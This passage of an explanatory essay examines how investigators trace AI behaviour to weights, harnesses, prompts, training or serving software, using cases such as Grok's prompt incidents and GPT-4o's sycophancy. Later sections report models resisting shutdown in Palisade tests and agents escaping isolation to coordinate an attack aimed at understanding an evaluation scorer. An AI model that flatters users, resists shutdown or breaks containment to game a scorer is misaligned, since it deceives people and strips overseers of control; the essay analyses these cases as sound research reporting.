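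However, the rate depends on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when the gap was more than a century. As in other knowledge conflicts, an implausible passage may make the model answer from memory instead, so the model may have taken some of the answers that Abbas and colleagues attribute to memory from the original passage.

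Missing citations may be the larger problem. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) reports a similar swap on 418 cited answers that each combined facts from several passages. Only 1.5% of the citations were to passages the answer did not depend on, but 20.7% of the passages it did depend on had no citation. These uncited passages were often intermediate links. For example, if someone asks where a film's director was born, the passage that names the director affects the answer even though it doesn't give the birthplace.

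### Tracing an answer to training examples

If an answer came from memory, its source is somewhere in the training text. Training examples are external causes too, but they affect a reply only through the weights. Removing one would therefore mean training the whole model again without it, which nobody can afford to do for billions of sentences. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

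$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(\theta^*, z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

Here *z* is the training example, *z′* is the output to be explained, and θ* is the trained weights. The loss *L* is high when the model gives a text a low probability, and ∇*L* lists how the loss changes with each weight. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the average loss over all the training data curves around θ*. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. Apart from a constant, $H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$ estimates how the weights would move if *z* had been left out of training, and the remaining factor converts that movement into a change in the loss on *z′*. A positive score means that the example made the output more likely.

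The influence estimate works well in simple cases. For example, if training sets a model's only weight to the average of ten returns periods, nine of 30 days and one of 14, the weight is 28.4. Without the 14-day example it would be 30, a rise of 1.6. The estimated rise is 1.44, which is the gap between 28.4 and 14 divided by the number of examples.

The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10<sup>18</sup> entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a popular approximation called EK-FAC still took five GPU-hours on a factual test with a 1-billion-parameter model, ten times as long as comparing the gradients directly.

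Estimates for single examples can also be nearly worthless even when estimates for groups are useful. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) tested its method on an image network small enough to retrain many times. The estimates correlated only 0.02 with the true effects of leaving out single examples, but 0.49 with the effects of leaving out random groups. Other leading methods did no better. One likely reason is that two training runs on the same data can differ by more than a single example's effect. Another is that leaving out one sentence about a 30-day returns period does little if the training text has a thousand more.

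Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence functions by retraining small GPT-2-style models. They removed sentences linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, from the training data and trained new models on the rest. For each fact that only the original model got right, they examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence. At most 35% of those sentences mentioned both names. On Wikipedia text, about two thirds mentioned only one. The methods did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the relevant construction.

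The method isn't necessarily wrong to pick a sentence that mentions only Warsaw, since that sentence may have made "Warsaw" a more likely answer in general. Removing the linking sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-covered facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model evidently reached many of its answers in other ways. As with text in the context, the training text that supports an answer isn't always the text that caused it.

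Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. If the shop's provider searched for the documents that most influenced "30 days", it should treat the results as candidates to test by retraining, not as proof of which documents caused the output.

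### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Removing something early in an agent's run can change everything that follows. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, learns that the customer bought her boots 20 days ago, writes "This is within the returns period" and issues a refund. If an engineer deletes the lookup result from the transcript but keeps the agent's remark, the refund will be almost as probable as before, because the remark still contains the relevant information. If she instead restarts the run without the lookup result, the agent may ask for a receipt. Editing the transcript shows only the result's direct effect on the last step, while restarting the run also includes its effects through the steps in between.

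Restarting is therefore usually the better test of a tool result, but it takes more care. The agent's choices vary from run to run, so the engineer has to repeat each version many times, as researchers do when they resample sentences of written reasoning. She also needs copies of the tools, because a test that uses the real ones might send the customer another refund.

Researchers who study failed runs define the decisive step in different ways. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest error for which correcting that step and continuing the run from there would have led to success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

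These definitions can give different answers. Suppose the support agent searches carelessly, gets the old returns page, tells the customer that she qualifies and then pays her. Correcting the search would have prevented the failure, but failure became inevitable only with the payment, because the agent could have checked the page's date at any point before that. An investigator who names the search would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, so the two benchmarks' accuracy figures aren't comparable.

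Restarting a long run from every step is impractical, so researchers often have a language model read the log instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes three ways to do this. The model can read the whole log at once, judge it step by step, or decide which half contains the mistake and keep halving until one step is left. However, the model only predicts what a correction would have done, and an engineer still has to make the correction to test the prediction.

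Halving also assumes that there is only one mistake. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents and steps. For example, the support agent might rely on the old page and also misread the order date, when either error alone would have led to the wrong refund. Correcting only one error would still leave the refund wrong, so no single step counts as decisive, just as each of the shop's two old pages scored 0. The engineer would have to correct both errors in the same run to see the refund disappear.

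## Where have investigations of deployed systems found the cause?

In published explanations, companies have attributed the behaviour of their deployed models to the harness, the instructions, a search result, the training and the software that runs the network. The strength of the evidence varies considerably. A shop with one assistant could test every possible cause in an afternoon, but companies with millions of users have to look for the cause after the event, among changes that several teams made within a few weeks.

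### One model, two harnesses

The clearest comparison comes from a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, in percent:

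| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The weights were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference between the two scores in each row. Reasoning effort changed the scores a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other. As with models A and B and the two returns pages, neither factor accounts for a fixed share of the result. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so gaps of a point or two mean little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness.

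The Provider Adapter changes two settings at once, and the scores don't show which mattered more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how each affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

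OpenAI adds that it trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning in the conversation. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore removes something the network learned to rely on. A model with different training might lose much less, so how much the harness matters depends partly on the weights.

When OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9%, many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did so without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The two scores therefore differ in both model and harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap that is still very large and is due to the model.

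### A coding agent that forgot its reasons

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced weeks of complaints about the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes. One was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and users saw the agent repeat itself and choose odd tools. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the bug, partly because two unrelated changes hid it from Anthropic's own staff. A corrected version ended the problem.

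Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and reversed this when users complained. The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final reply. Engineers measured the effect of each line in the instructions by removing it, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. They removed the instruction four days after adding it.

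The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the harness was to blame, not the models. This is right about why Claude Code got worse between February and April on models that had done better before. It is less obvious for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on the same day as the word limits. Nobody outside Anthropic had used that model in Claude Code without the limits, so the evidence has to come from the removal test. And Anthropic added the limits because Opus 4.7 tends to write too much, which is a fact about its weights.

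### Three lines of instructions

In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. A baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics got one of these replies, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Nothing in the podcast's question explains the reply, so the likely cause was something that many conversations had in common. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on the morning of 14 May had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process and that xAI reversed it.

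Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that an update to code upstream of the bot had added a set of old instructions the night before. This time xAI described an experiment in which its engineers ran ablations, removing parts to see what changed, and identified three lines. One was an instruction to be blunt and not worry about offending the "politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The old instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot and removed them.

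xAI's explanation includes the posts that Grok was answering. The instructions made Grok match the tone of a thread, and some threads contained hate speech, so the same three lines might have done little harm in a thread about gardening. The statement gives no figures from the ablations, and it doesn't say whether one line would have been enough.

According to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That is a reasonable answer to why Grok behaved differently on 8 July than on 6 July, if xAI did not change the weights in between. However, another model given the same instructions might have refused to echo the same posts. Testing this would require running several models with the three lines and the same threads. Elon Musk's explanation at the time, that Grok had been "too compliant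 to user prompts", sounds more like a description of the model.

### The repair may be somewhere else

A week later, the scandal itself was affecting Grok's answers. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet. It found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI also said that when people asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

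xAI could not delete the meme from the web. It added instructions that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to form its views independently. The instructions had not caused either problem, except perhaps by leaving something out. The search results supplied the offensive name, while the tendency to look for the company's opinion presumably came from training. A change that stops a behaviour therefore need not be a change to whatever started it.

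OpenAI used the same kind of repair in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to training, though someone who saw only the first repair might have attributed it to the instructions.

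During that training, several reward signals rated the model's responses, and the model became more likely to produce highly rated ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it calls an "early assessment", OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that people may prefer agreeable answers.

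Restoring the old model is good evidence that the update was responsible, but it doesn't show what each change in the update contributed. To isolate the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train a version without it and compare that version with the updated model. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. Perhaps only the combination did harm, but OpenAI's deployment tests did not measure flattery, so they might have missed the effect of a single change.

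OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* gives more specific evidence from a newer training case. It investigates why OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that it accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response thus had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. The investigators found that a reward signal used to train the personality scored answers with creature words higher than similar answers without them.

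The Nerdy setting explains why one GPT-5.1 user saw more mentions of goblins than another, and the reward explains why the setting had this effect. Some of the habit also spread to conversations without the setting. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

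### Same weights, same context, different answer

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults in the software that runs Anthropic's models. The faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 without any change to the weights.

| Fault | Effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts | Worse replies; 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing |
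| A wrong setting on some servers gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | Reversing the change |
| A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned wrong results | The best token could drop out of consideration | Reversing the change, then an exact method |

The third fault is the hardest to reconcile with the weights-only claim. The network could compute suitable probabilities, and the decoder could then discard the most probable token. A researcher who traced every activation up to those probabilities would have predicted a better answer than the customer received.

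That fault also shows how hard it can be to name a single cause. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the best token, and they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they thought was the underlying problem and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and its removal triggered the bad replies. The bug was hard to study because it could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

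Even software without a bug can produce different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave an open Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at a temperature of 0 so that the decoder always took the most probable token. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

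The differences came from rounding, which varied with the number of requests in a batch. When the researchers rewrote the relevant operations to remove this dependence, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The change slowed the server down, but it gave strong evidence for the cause. How busy the server was explains why two users got different answers at the same point in the text. Explaining why the two phrases were close enough in probability for rounding to change which one was chosen requires looking at the weights.

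### Why did some models resist a shutdown?

Researchers sometimes agree on what a model did and still disagree about the cause. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported on models that learned, while working through a series of simple problems, that their computer was about to shut down. Some prevented the shutdown and kept working, in certain cases despite an instruction to allow it. One possible explanation is that training had given them a tendency to keep themselves running, or to remove obstacles to finishing a task.

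Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that unclear instructions were causing models to resist shutdown. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop the model from finishing, but it didn't make clear which took priority. When the researchers added wording that gave the shutdown priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. This result fits an attempt to follow conflicting instructions better than a strong drive to keep running, which should have persisted after the clarification.

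Palisade replied by testing clearer instructions on more models. Clearer wording often reduced the resistance, but some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to. Resistance also tended to rise when the prompt suggested that the model would never run again. Ambiguity alone gives no reason to expect this rise, because the suggestion doesn't change which of the two orders takes priority. The rise could be a sign of self-preservation, or the suggestion could trigger associations with stories in which machines fight for survival. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

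Palisade also found that models were less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority. Neither side's explanation accounts for this. Some models also complied with the same wording that others ignored, so ambiguity can't fully explain the differences between them, which must come from the models themselves.

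### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

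The failed isolation helps explain how the agents could act together, and the scoring helps explain their aim, which they might not have had in an ordinary deployment without a scorer. But a test setting that encourages an attack explains only part of their behaviour, because a different model in that setting might have kept to its task. If the agents all ran on the same weights, those weights also can't explain why 700 joined and the others didn't. The messages each agent had read would be worth checking for the cause of that difference.

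OpenAI later built an evaluation modelled on the incident and used it to test Astra. Such a test makes sense only if some of the cause can reappear in a new model, since OpenAI could have fixed a purely external cause by repairing the isolation.

### Who is responsible?

Most of these companies investigated their own products, and they had an interest in blaming the prompt rather than the weights. A company can delete a faulty prompt and tell customers that the model was sound all along, whereas a fault in the weights raises doubts about every product that uses them. xAI made the more convenient claim when it said the July cause was independent of the model, and it published no comparison with other models that would let anyone judge that claim.

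A company can also avoid blame by attributing a behaviour to the inside of the model. OpenAI's account of the flattery refers to reward signals that only OpenAI has, so nobody else can test it by retraining GPT-4o without one of them. OpenAI did accept the blame, since it had launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. Another company could say "it emerged in training" as if nobody were responsible, and outsiders would have little evidence to dispute it.

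Some explanations are much easier to check than others. ARC Prize ran both of its harnesses itself and has published the testing code. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the Feynman experiment, because the model and the modified operations are public. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub after the May incident. Users can also collect their own evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms she identified closely matched Anthropic's later account, but users can't tell from their own logs which of Anthropic's changes was responsible.

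A fault outside the model can still be within the company's control. xAI trained Grok, wrote its instructions and ran the code that added the old instructions. The engineer who has to repair the fault needs to know where it is, but its location hardly affects whether xAI should answer for the result. Location matters more to responsibility when different organisations control different parts, as when a shop buys access to a model and maintains its own documents.

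Responsibility also depends on why nobody caught the fault. After July, a group of US lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had introduced since May and whether its tests before release had shown any warning signs (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). Nobody could answer those questions by examining Grok's circuits. Anthropic said it was slow to catch its own fault in 2026 because many staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one and its tests of the new instruction were too narrow.

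The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model. Whether a persuasive email does harm depends on who sends it, and the request to the model usually doesn't show whether the sender is a charity or a fraudster. They concluded that many defences have to be outside the model, such as in email filters. The flattery case partly supports them, because flattery does more damage in a product that people turn to for personal advice, and OpenAI admitted that it had paid too little attention to this use.

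Their critics can reply that some dispositions carry over with the weights from one deployment to another. Mentions of goblins appeared in both Codex and ChatGPT, which have different harnesses and instructions, and persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a tendency to flatter or to resist shutdown could carry over in the same way. Whether that tendency does harm would still depend on the deployment, which is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor said about the email.

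The people who can act on such a disposition are not always the people who deploy the model. OpenAI could reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight because every conversation ran on its servers and used its system prompt. If it had published the weights, downloaded copies would have kept the tendency to flatter, and each operator would have had to discover it and write a patch.
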